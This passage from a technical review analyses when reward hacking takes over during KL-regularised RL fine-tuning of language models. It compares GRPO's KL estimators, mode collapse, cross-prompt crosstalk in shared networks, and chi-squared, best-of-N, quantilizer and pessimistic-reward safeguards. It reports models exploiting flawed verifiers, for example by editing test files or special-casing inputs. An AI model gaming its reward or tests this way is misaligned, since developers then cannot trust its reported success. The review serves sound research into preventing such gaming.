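| w − 1 − ln w | Loss (usual in GRPO) | No | Stable |

They first checked the gradients on a model small enough for exact calculation, which writes strings of zeros and ones. The probability of the next one depends on how many have come before. Over 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, only the plain estimate in the reward kept a small bias. They then trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. The plain estimate in the loss made Qwen2.5-7B unstable at β = 0.1 and β = 1. The combination with the correct gradient gave the best accuracy on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

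The method in the last row of the table matters most for exploits, because it is stable and widely used but does not lead to the calculated optimum. Averaged over the policy's choice of a token, its gradient is the sum over tokens of π_ref times the gradient of −ln π, which is the gradient of the forward KL divergence for that token with the earlier tokens held fixed. A training log can therefore show the reverse divergence while the updates follow the gradient of the forward one. The forward divergence hardly depends on how rare an exploit was under the reference policy.

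This explains why, under GRPO's usual penalty with β = 0.1, an exploit consisting of one very improbable token settles at a share of about 90%. That policy has a reverse divergence of 12.1 nats, so it scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 12.1 = −0.31 on the objective the developer meant to maximize, while the untrained model scores almost exactly zero. Such a run would leave the model worse off than no training by that measure, and it could look stable throughout.

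In fast training systems, the model that generates responses often lags behind the model being trained. Shah and colleagues note that none of the four combinations has a correct gradient in that case. A KL term can still stabilize training, which is a practical reason to keep it, but the resulting policy has no known relation to the exponential tilt.

### When the network cannot represent the tilt

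Even with perfect gradients, training cannot reach a policy that the network cannot represent. Dymetman points to results showing that, for some simple verifiers, no standard language model can match the reference model conditioned on acceptance. Memorizing one accepted response is much easier, because the network only has to make one particular token very likely at each position.

Once β is small enough, whichever of two policies has the higher pass rate scores higher. If the policies that pass most reliably repeat a few memorized answers, a small β favors them. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, because it rests on general observations about what is easy for networks.

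He illustrates it with a vocabulary of three tokens and responses of length three. The verifier accepts a response if the last token equals the first, which is true of nine of the 27 possible responses. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which conditions each token only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the third. He computed the objective exactly and optimized the policy by gradient ascent, starting from the reference model.

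| β | What the trained bigram policy does |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gives (0,0,0) 37% of the time and spreads the rest over about 19 responses |
| 0.2 | Gives one of the three responses that repeat a single token 97% of the time |
| 0.1 | Gives (0,0,0) 97% of the time |
| 0.01 | Gives (0,0,0) 99.6% of the time |

The exact optimum at small β would give 49% of its probability to the six accepted responses that the policy no longer produces. The bigram family contains policies much closer to that optimum, but they pass less often. One passes only 39% of the time, and no small β would select it.

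The limits of the bigram model explain only part of the collapse. To pass every time, the policy has to infer the first token from the second, so each second token can go with only one first token. This limits the policy to at most three of the nine accepted responses, but it could still use all three. If the reference model gave all 27 responses equal probability, a policy spread evenly over three accepted responses would have a divergence of ln 9, or 2.2 nats, and a policy with a single response would have 3.3. Both always pass, so the objective is 1.1β higher for the spread-out policy. Gradient ascent missed that better policy at β = 0.1, so the last part of the collapse, from three responses to one, is a failure of optimization. Dymetman also found a collapse at small β with a policy that could represent the optimum exactly, and he attributes it to the steep early pull towards passing.

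As a result, equal rewards may no longer protect against an exploit. In the earlier example, the reference model solves the task honestly in 30% of its responses and cheats in 0.1%, and the tilt keeps cheats at 0.33% of accepted answers. Suppose the network can never raise its honest pass rate above 90%, but the exploit always works because it is the same few lines every time. The honest policy has a divergence of 0.8 nats and the always-cheating policy 6.9, so cheating scores higher once β falls below 0.1/6.1, or about 0.016. The exploit's greater reliability gives it a reward advantage of 0.1, which creates a critical β that is absent from the exact calculation.

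### Whether the objective itself asks for collapse

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the objective rather than to the network, as Dymetman does. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), they argue that the usual settings, a weak penalty and the same reward for every correct answer, tend to define a target that is already concentrated on one kind of answer. A better network or optimizer would then only bring the model closer to that collapsed target.

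The optimum can be less varied than the reference model, because the tilt favors correct solutions without changing their relative frequencies. If the reference model gives one correct solution a thousand times as often as all other correct solutions combined, the optimum does too, and as β falls that solution approaches 99.9% of all responses. The reference model may have looked varied because most of its variety was in wrong answers.

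The two accounts agree about what developers will see at small β but disagree about whether the exact optimum is diverse. Checking how varied the filtered model's responses are shows which account fits a particular case. In Dymetman's example, the filtered responses have an entropy of about 2.0, equivalent to about seven equally likely answers, while the trained policy's entropy is about 0.04, so the collapse is not a property of the optimum. Where the filtered responses are nearly all alike, GX-Chen and colleagues' account fits.

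If the target is lopsided, the threshold calculation still predicts the exploit share, and a developer who wants a different share has to change the reward, the penalty or the reference model. But if the network misses the target, the trained model may use the exploit all the time even when the calculation predicts that it will be rare.

### One network for all prompts

The tilt treats each prompt as a separate problem, with its own odds and threshold. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one changes its behavior on the others. Li and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment with 64 multiplication problems.

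The experiment varied how many of the 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all of them. Each problem always accepted exactly one wrong answer, so an ordinary audit would measure the same verifier error rate in every condition. Each run trained a two-layer network with about 100,000 parameters for 400 steps without a KL penalty, with ten random seeds per condition. The hack fraction started at 0.128. It fell to 0.025 when every problem accepted a different wrong answer and rose to 0.160 when all 64 accepted the same one.

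The cause is a kind of crosstalk. Under exact gradient ascent, the log-probability of answer y to problem x changes at the rate

(1/N) Σ Cov[ r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′)) ],

where the sum runs over all N problems x′ and the covariance over the policy's answers y′ to each. K measures how far a parameter change that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. If every problem had its own parameters, K would be zero between different problems and only the problem's own term would remain.

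Training compares each reward with the average pass rate V. A wrong answer, say 37, earns 1 − V more than average on a problem that accepts it, which makes it more likely, and V less than average on a problem that rejects it, which makes it less likely. Because the network's parameters are shared, the updates from different problems add up. If a fraction u of the problems accept 37 and the network gives it the same probability on all of them, the total is proportional to u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

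At the starting pass rate of 0.475, a wrong answer that every problem accepts gets a push of +0.525, and one that a single problem accepts gets −0.46. The pass rate rises during training, so an answer that half the problems accept could gain at first and lose later. The verifier's overall error rate does not appear in the expression. When the team varied the error rate and the number of problems that accept the same wrong answer over equal ranges, the number of problems explained 43% of the variance in the log odds of cheating, and the error rate explained 12%.

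The formula predicts the direction of the effect but not where the boundary lies. The network initially gave a wrong answer about 3.3% probability on the one problem that accepted it and 0.5% elsewhere, which weakens the push from the problems that reject it. Identical answers are also only one of several channels through which problems affect each other. The sign predicted from this channel matched the exact cross-problem effect on 70% of individual problems, and the remaining channels were about as large.

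To confirm that sharing the network was responsible, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy, starting from the same weights. The hack fraction then rose by only 0.002 with each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same answer, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 0.021 for the shared network. When all problems accepted the same answer, the copies' hack fraction ended 0.090 below its starting value, and they answered 95.9% of problems correctly.

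The copies did not stay at the inherited value either. The ordinary gradient favors whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more probable, at a rate proportional to the difference between their probabilities. In this experiment the correct answer usually starts out more probable, so it tends to win. On a hard task where the exploit is more common than honest success, the gradient would favor the exploit.

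### Step size and pooled averages

The hack fraction rose with sharing at every learning rate for which training converged. Depending on the learning rate, the fraction ended above or below its starting value.

| Learning rate (Adam) | Change when each problem accepts its own wrong answer | Change when all accept the same one | Final verifier reward when all accept the same one |
|---|---|---|---|
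| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 0.997 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 1.000 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 1.000 |

The 0.160 quoted above comes from the second row, which the team chose because it has the smallest learning rate whose final reward is within 0.001 of the best. A developer could apply this rule without knowing the right answers. Even there, the ten seeds ended between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median of 0.11, so one bad run raised the average. At the next higher learning rate, cheating reached about 73% with an equally perfect reward. Training with GRPO's sampling produced a rise of 0.663 when all problems shared the answer, and plain gradient descent ended with a hack fraction of 1.

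These runs had no penalty, so the path of training determined which of the many full-reward policies the network reached. With a penalty of β = 0.3, training did reach the composition that the tilt predicts, and the network returned to its inherited hack fraction. At β = 0.001, the penalty favors that composition so slightly that the learning rate probably matters more.

Measuring a departure from the optimum also requires averaging per-prompt rates, because the pooled rate changes even at the optimum. Suppose the reference model passes one prompt 90% of the time, with 5% of accepted answers wrong, and another 10% of the time, with 40% wrong. Pooled over both, 8.5% of accepted answers are wrong. At a very small β, the exact optimum passes both prompts nearly every time, and the pooled figure rises to 22.5%. In the multiplication experiment, the same kind of drift is 0.057, which is larger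 than the +0.028 in the table.

Li and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments disagree because some exploits are shared across tasks and others are not. The faulty tests in Zhang's study accepted different wrong programs on each task, and cheating did not grow. Khalifa and colleagues' models could edit the test file, which works on every puzzle, and cheating spread. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured the crosstalk in either setting. Zhang's models also showed no sign of the suppression seen in the small network when every problem had its own wrong answer.

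If the explanation holds, developers should repair shared errors first. To test this, the team started from a network that had learned one wrong answer shared by all problems and another specific to each problem. One repair removed the shared answer from the verifier's accepted list, and the other removed all the problem-specific ones. Each repair fixed 64 errors. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At three times the learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so developers could not have told from the training logs which repair had worked.

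## What other penalties do to the threshold

Under a KL penalty, the threshold depends on an exploit's rarity only through its logarithm. Other penalties and selection rules treat rarity differently, and several also make the reward's size matter less.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. Many penalties have the form β Σ π_ref(y) · f(w(y)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Lagrange's method then gives one condition per response:

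r(y) = β f′(w(y)) + c.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses this condition to compare penalties. For KL divergence, f(w) = w ln w, which has slope ln w + 1. Solving the condition for w gives the exponential tilt, and the logarithm in the threshold is the inverse of that exponential.

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) has f(w) = (w − 1)², whose slope is 2(w − 1). The optimum is therefore linear in the reward:

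w(y) = 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/(2β),

where r̄ is the mean reward under the reference model. If this gives a negative number for some response, the optimum never produces that response, and the constant shifts to keep the total at 1. For an exploit with reference probability p, competing with honest answers that all earn the same reward, the exploit share is

p + p(1 − p) · Δr/(2β).

In the running example, this comes to six in a million at β = 0.1 and eleven in a million at β = 0.05, compared with 2.2% and 99.8% under KL. The share reaches one half when β is about p · Δr, or one millionth of the reward advantage, compared with 0.072 under KL. For a one-in-a-trillion exploit, the critical β is a trillionth of the advantage. (Some papers, including that of Huang and colleagues, define χ² with an extra factor of ½, which doubles these values.)

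The switch is also more gradual than under KL. Raising the exploit share from 10% to 90% requires cutting β by a factor of nine, compared with a 27% cut under KL. At half the critical β, the share reaches exactly 100%, which can't happen under KL.

Huang and colleagues add a KL penalty to the χ² penalty because their training method needs every response to keep nonzero probability. The optimal factor w then solves w + ln w = (r − c)/β. They prove that w is at most a constant times 1 + R_max/β, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The corresponding limit for KL alone is exp(R_max/β). In the running example at β = 0.1, the exploit's probability rises by a factor of 8.8 with the mixed penalty and about 22,000 with KL alone.

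### A comparison at equal strength

The coefficients for KL and χ² are on different scales, so a critical β of 0.000001 does not by itself make χ² a better safeguard. Always using the exploit produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a χ² divergence of 999,999. A developer who switched to χ² and kept the old β would also lose most of the honest improvement on hard tasks, and would probably lower β until that improvement returned.

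The comparison is fairer if both coefficients multiply the probability of a rare successful response by the same factor, say 1,000. For a reward advantage of 1, that requires β = 0.1448 with KL and β = 0.0005 with χ². The table shows the share of the one-in-a-million exploit at these settings as its reward advantage grows.

| Reward advantage | KL, β = 0.1448 | χ², β = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
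| 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

With a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, the reward advantage is at most 1, so the two penalties differ little once the developer has matched them. χ² works better when an exploit can earn much more than expected, as it can with a learned reward model, because doubling the reward advantage squares the factor under KL but only doubles it under χ².

### Errors in a learned reward

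Huang and colleagues prefer χ² because it limits the effect of a reward model's errors. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference model's responses, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average error on a new policy's responses is at most ε · √(1 + χ²). For example, if the reward model overrates an exploit by 1 and is otherwise correct, and the reference model produces that exploit one time in a million, ε is 0.001. For a policy that always uses the exploit, √(1 + χ²) is 1,000, so the bound is 1, which equals the reward model's actual average error on that policy's responses.

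The paper's worked example shows how such an error can arise. A developer has n human comparisons between responses from the reference model. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe answer with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have a probability of 1/(2n) each, with true rewards of 1 and 0. All other answers earn 0. There is a substantial chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their scores.

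The worse rare answer is now an exploit with a reward advantage of 0.5 over the safe answer and a log-improbability of ln n. The threshold rule gives a critical β of 1/(2 ln n), and Huang and colleagues find that the KL policy fails at every β up to this value. With a million comparisons, the critical β is 0.036.

A KL penalty can still work here if β is somewhat higher. The optimum stays within 0.01 of the safe answer's reward when β is between about 0.05 and 0.13. With the mixed penalty, the workable range is about 0.00001 to 0.086, so the developer can be wrong about β by a factor of thousands. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no KL coefficient gives a good result.

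Huang and colleagues tested the mixed penalty through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. By the exponential tilt, the reward for which a policy is optimal must be β ln w plus a constant, so DPO fits this implied reward to the human preferences. They replaced ln w with w + ln w and called the result χPO. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to a baseline.

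| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and the KL penalty is within the noise of three random seeds. χPO does much better with a smaller β or longer training, but part of that gain comes from its stronger penalty. At the same β, the χPO policy stayed much closer to the reference model, even when measured by KL divergence. The results show that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β, but not that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

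### Divergence over states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also recommend χ², for agents that act over many steps. They call a reward a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, which plays the part of the reference model. Let ρ be that correlation, and measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that the gain in true reward is at least

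(1/ρ) · [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ].

For example, with a correlation of 0.8, a policy that gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward at a χ² divergence of 4 must gain at least 1 standard deviation of true reward.

Their objective therefore subtracts λ√χ². The square root brings back an abrupt switch, and unlike the KL switch, this one is a true jump. In the running example, √χ² is 1,000 times the exploit share, apart from a negligible constant, so both the reward and the penalty grow linearly with the share. If λ is above one thousandth of the reward advantage, the optimum leaves the exploit at one in a million, and if λ is lower, it always cheats.

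The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation, or state. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the policies visit each state instead. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy can choose insulin doses only slightly smaller than the base policy's at each step and still, over time, push the patient's glucose, which is part of the state, far outside the healthy range.

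A second network, trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior, estimates the divergence over states. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, at the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
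| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Including states in the penalty helped more than switching from KL to χ². When the penalty covered only actions, χ² beat KL in two environments and lost in three, mostly by small margins. In glucose control, neither action-only penalty improved on the base policy, but both penalties that included states cut its loss by about a third.

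For a chatbot that answers each prompt once, the prompt is the only state, so the two kinds of divergence are the same. The 0.13-point advantage of χ² there is smaller than the variation between seeds under KL (0.27). Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between the two kinds to matter for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. But their network would have trouble with a one-in-a-million state, because its sample of the base policy's behavior would rarely contain one.

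### Best-of-N and quantilizers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and select among its responses. If the exploit scores higher than every honest answer, best-of-N sampling returns it whenever at least one of the N responses drawn from the reference model is an exploit. This happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

This formula does not include the reward advantage, so an exploit that scores a billion points more than honest answers is no more likely to win than one that scores slightly more. Heavy-tailed rewards therefore do not raise its share. For the one-in-a-million exploit, the share is 0.0016% with N = 16, 0.1% with N = 1,000 and 1% with N = 10,000. It reaches one half at N ≈ 693,000.

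Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any class of responses by at most N, so its KL divergence is at most ln N. For N = 10,000, that bound is 9.2 nats. A policy with that KL budget could use the exploit in 71% of its responses, compared with 1% for best-of-N. Best-of-N still came within 2% of the best possible reward in the measurements by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. It spreads its divergence over many good responses and cannot concentrate it on one very rare kind.

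A variant called soft best-of-N picks one of the N draws with probability proportional to exp(r/β). As N grows, it approaches the exponential tilt, so the exploit's share approaches its value at the KL optimum. At a moderate N, the number of draws still limits that share, which is below 0.1% at every β when N = 1,000.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, directly limit how much a response's probability can be multiplied. A quantilizer ranks the reference model's responses by reward and samples from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the resulting guarantee. If some responses do harm that the reward leaves out, sampling from the top 10% multiplies the reference model's expected harm by at most 10, and sampling from the top 1% multiplies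 it by at most 100.

The guarantee holds because a quantilizer makes no response more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model. When q is 1%, the one-in-a-million exploit therefore has a probability of at most 0.01%, whatever its reward. Its probability can reach one half only when q falls to two in a million. If each use of the exploit does 100 units of damage, the expected damage is 0.0001 under the reference model, at most 0.01 under the quantilizer with q = 1%, and 99.8 at the KL optimum with β = 0.05.

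*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The random choice is very likely safe, but a strong optimizer might pick the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where trustworthy distributions come from. If the reference model already cheats in 1.2% of its responses and the exploit scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% always cheats.

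The limit also weakens with repeated use. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a language model's exploit consists of two unusual tokens, each with a reference probability of one in a thousand. Quantilizing whole responses at q = 1% limits the exploit's probability to 0.01%, but quantilizing each token at q = 1% can raise each token's probability to 10% and the exploit's to 1%. Resetting the reference compounds the increases in the same way.

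Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. He trained networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward, then compared them with ordinary imitation and with reinforcement learning on that proxy. In one task, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true score depended only on how far it travelled and how long it stayed up.

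In all three tasks, reinforcement learning learned to game the proxy, and the quantilizers scored better than it did on the true reward. On the robot task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, but the less selective ones did not. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including on the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the networks only approximate the ideal quantilizer and learn from a limited set of demonstrations. The pinball set had 380 games, so its top 1% would be about four games.

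### Tempering the reference

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but exaggerates the reference model's preferences. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise each reference probability to a power α, which gives the optimum

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β).

In the notation used here, this is the same as adding β(α − 1) ln π_ref(y) to the reward. The log odds between two individual responses become Δr/β − αL. With α = 2, an exploit that is a million times less likely than the honest answer has a critical β of 0.036 instead of 0.072. Squaring the probabilities makes the exploit as hard to reach as one that is a trillion times less likely than the honest answer would be at α = 1.

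The same formula can fail badly for long answers, because α acts on each response rather than on the total probability of a class. The total probability of honest programs is spread over a huge number of variants. A 200-token honest program may have a log-probability of −139, while a short exploit with a single fixed form has −13.8. Raising the probabilities to a power above 1 then shrinks each honest program's probability by a far larger factor than the exploit's. If all honest programs are equally likely, α = 1.1 is enough to raise the exploit from one in a million to about a fifth of all responses, even if the exploit earns no extra reward.

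The method is safer when there are few possible answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions about images, with at most five possible answers, and on school mathematics. They chose α and the weight on the reward together, using a small set of questions with known correct answers, rather than setting α from an exploit's rarity. They report that this made the models more robust to errors in the reward while preserving performance.

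### Pessimistic rewards

A developer can also reduce Δr by lowering the score of any response whose reward is uncertain. Hahami and colleagues derive a closed form for this by letting an adversary change the reward's probability distribution while paying a KL penalty of its own. With the same coefficient β for both penalties, the pessimistic reward is

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the possible rewards of one response. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β).

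Suppose ten reward models score the one-in-a-million exploit. Eight give it 1, two give it 0, and all ten give honest answers 0. If the reward is the average score, the exploit has an advantage of 0.8, and at β = 0.05 its share of the optimum is 90%. The pessimistic reward at the same β is only 0.08, which gives a share of five in a million. Lowering β further can't raise the share above that, because the tilt multiplies the exploit's odds by 1/E[exp(−r/β)], which can't exceed 5 when a fifth of the models give the exploit 0.

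This strong limit depends on using the same coefficient for both penalties, as Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity. If the adversary's coefficient is ten times the policy's, the limit becomes 5^10, or nearly ten million, and the exploit can take over when β is small enough.

Pessimism also depends on the reward models disagreeing. If all ten give the exploit 1, the pessimistic reward is 1 and the share is 99.8%, as before. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work showing that groups of reward models can make the same mistakes. A flawed test suite gives full marks every time to a program that special-cases its inputs, so its scores show no uncertainty to penalize.

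Ackermann and colleagues tried a gradient penalty in place of the KL penalty. This penalty involves neither the exploit's rarity nor its reward advantage, so it has no comparable threshold.

### The cost to rare good answers

One argument for the KL penalty is that these rules block rare excellent answers as well as rare exploits. For a given reward, every formula above that limits an exploit because it is rare depends only on its probability under the reference model. If a correct proof has a reference probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns it 0.1% of the time and a quantilizer with q = 1% returns it at most 0.01% of the time. The KL optimum at β = 0.05 returns it 99.8% of the time. Pessimism has a similar drawback if two of ten reward models fail to recognize the proof.

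The proof may also deserve a much higher reward than ordinary answers. That larger reward can overcome the proof's rarity under KL, but it makes no difference under best-of-N. MIRI accepts a version of this tradeoff in its announcement, which says that agents that avoid extreme strategies give up some of the benefits of very capable systems along with the risks.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the reward is likely to be wrong. In Carey's worst-case comparison, quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the proxy can overrate a response by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If only overrating is limited, either imitating the demonstrations or fully optimizing the proxy gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

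Huang and colleagues acknowledge the worry that χ² is too conservative, but in their worked example no method could reliably have chosen the best rare answer, because nothing in the data distinguished it from the worst one. Reward models trained on human preferences often have the same problem, because their training data contain few or no one-in-a-million responses. A formal proof checker can verify a proof unlike any that came before, so the case for letting a high reward overcome rarity is much stronger there, provided the checker itself has no flaw.

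Even then, training can reinforce such a proof only after sampling it, so a real run with a KL penalty may fall far short of the 99.8% at the optimum.
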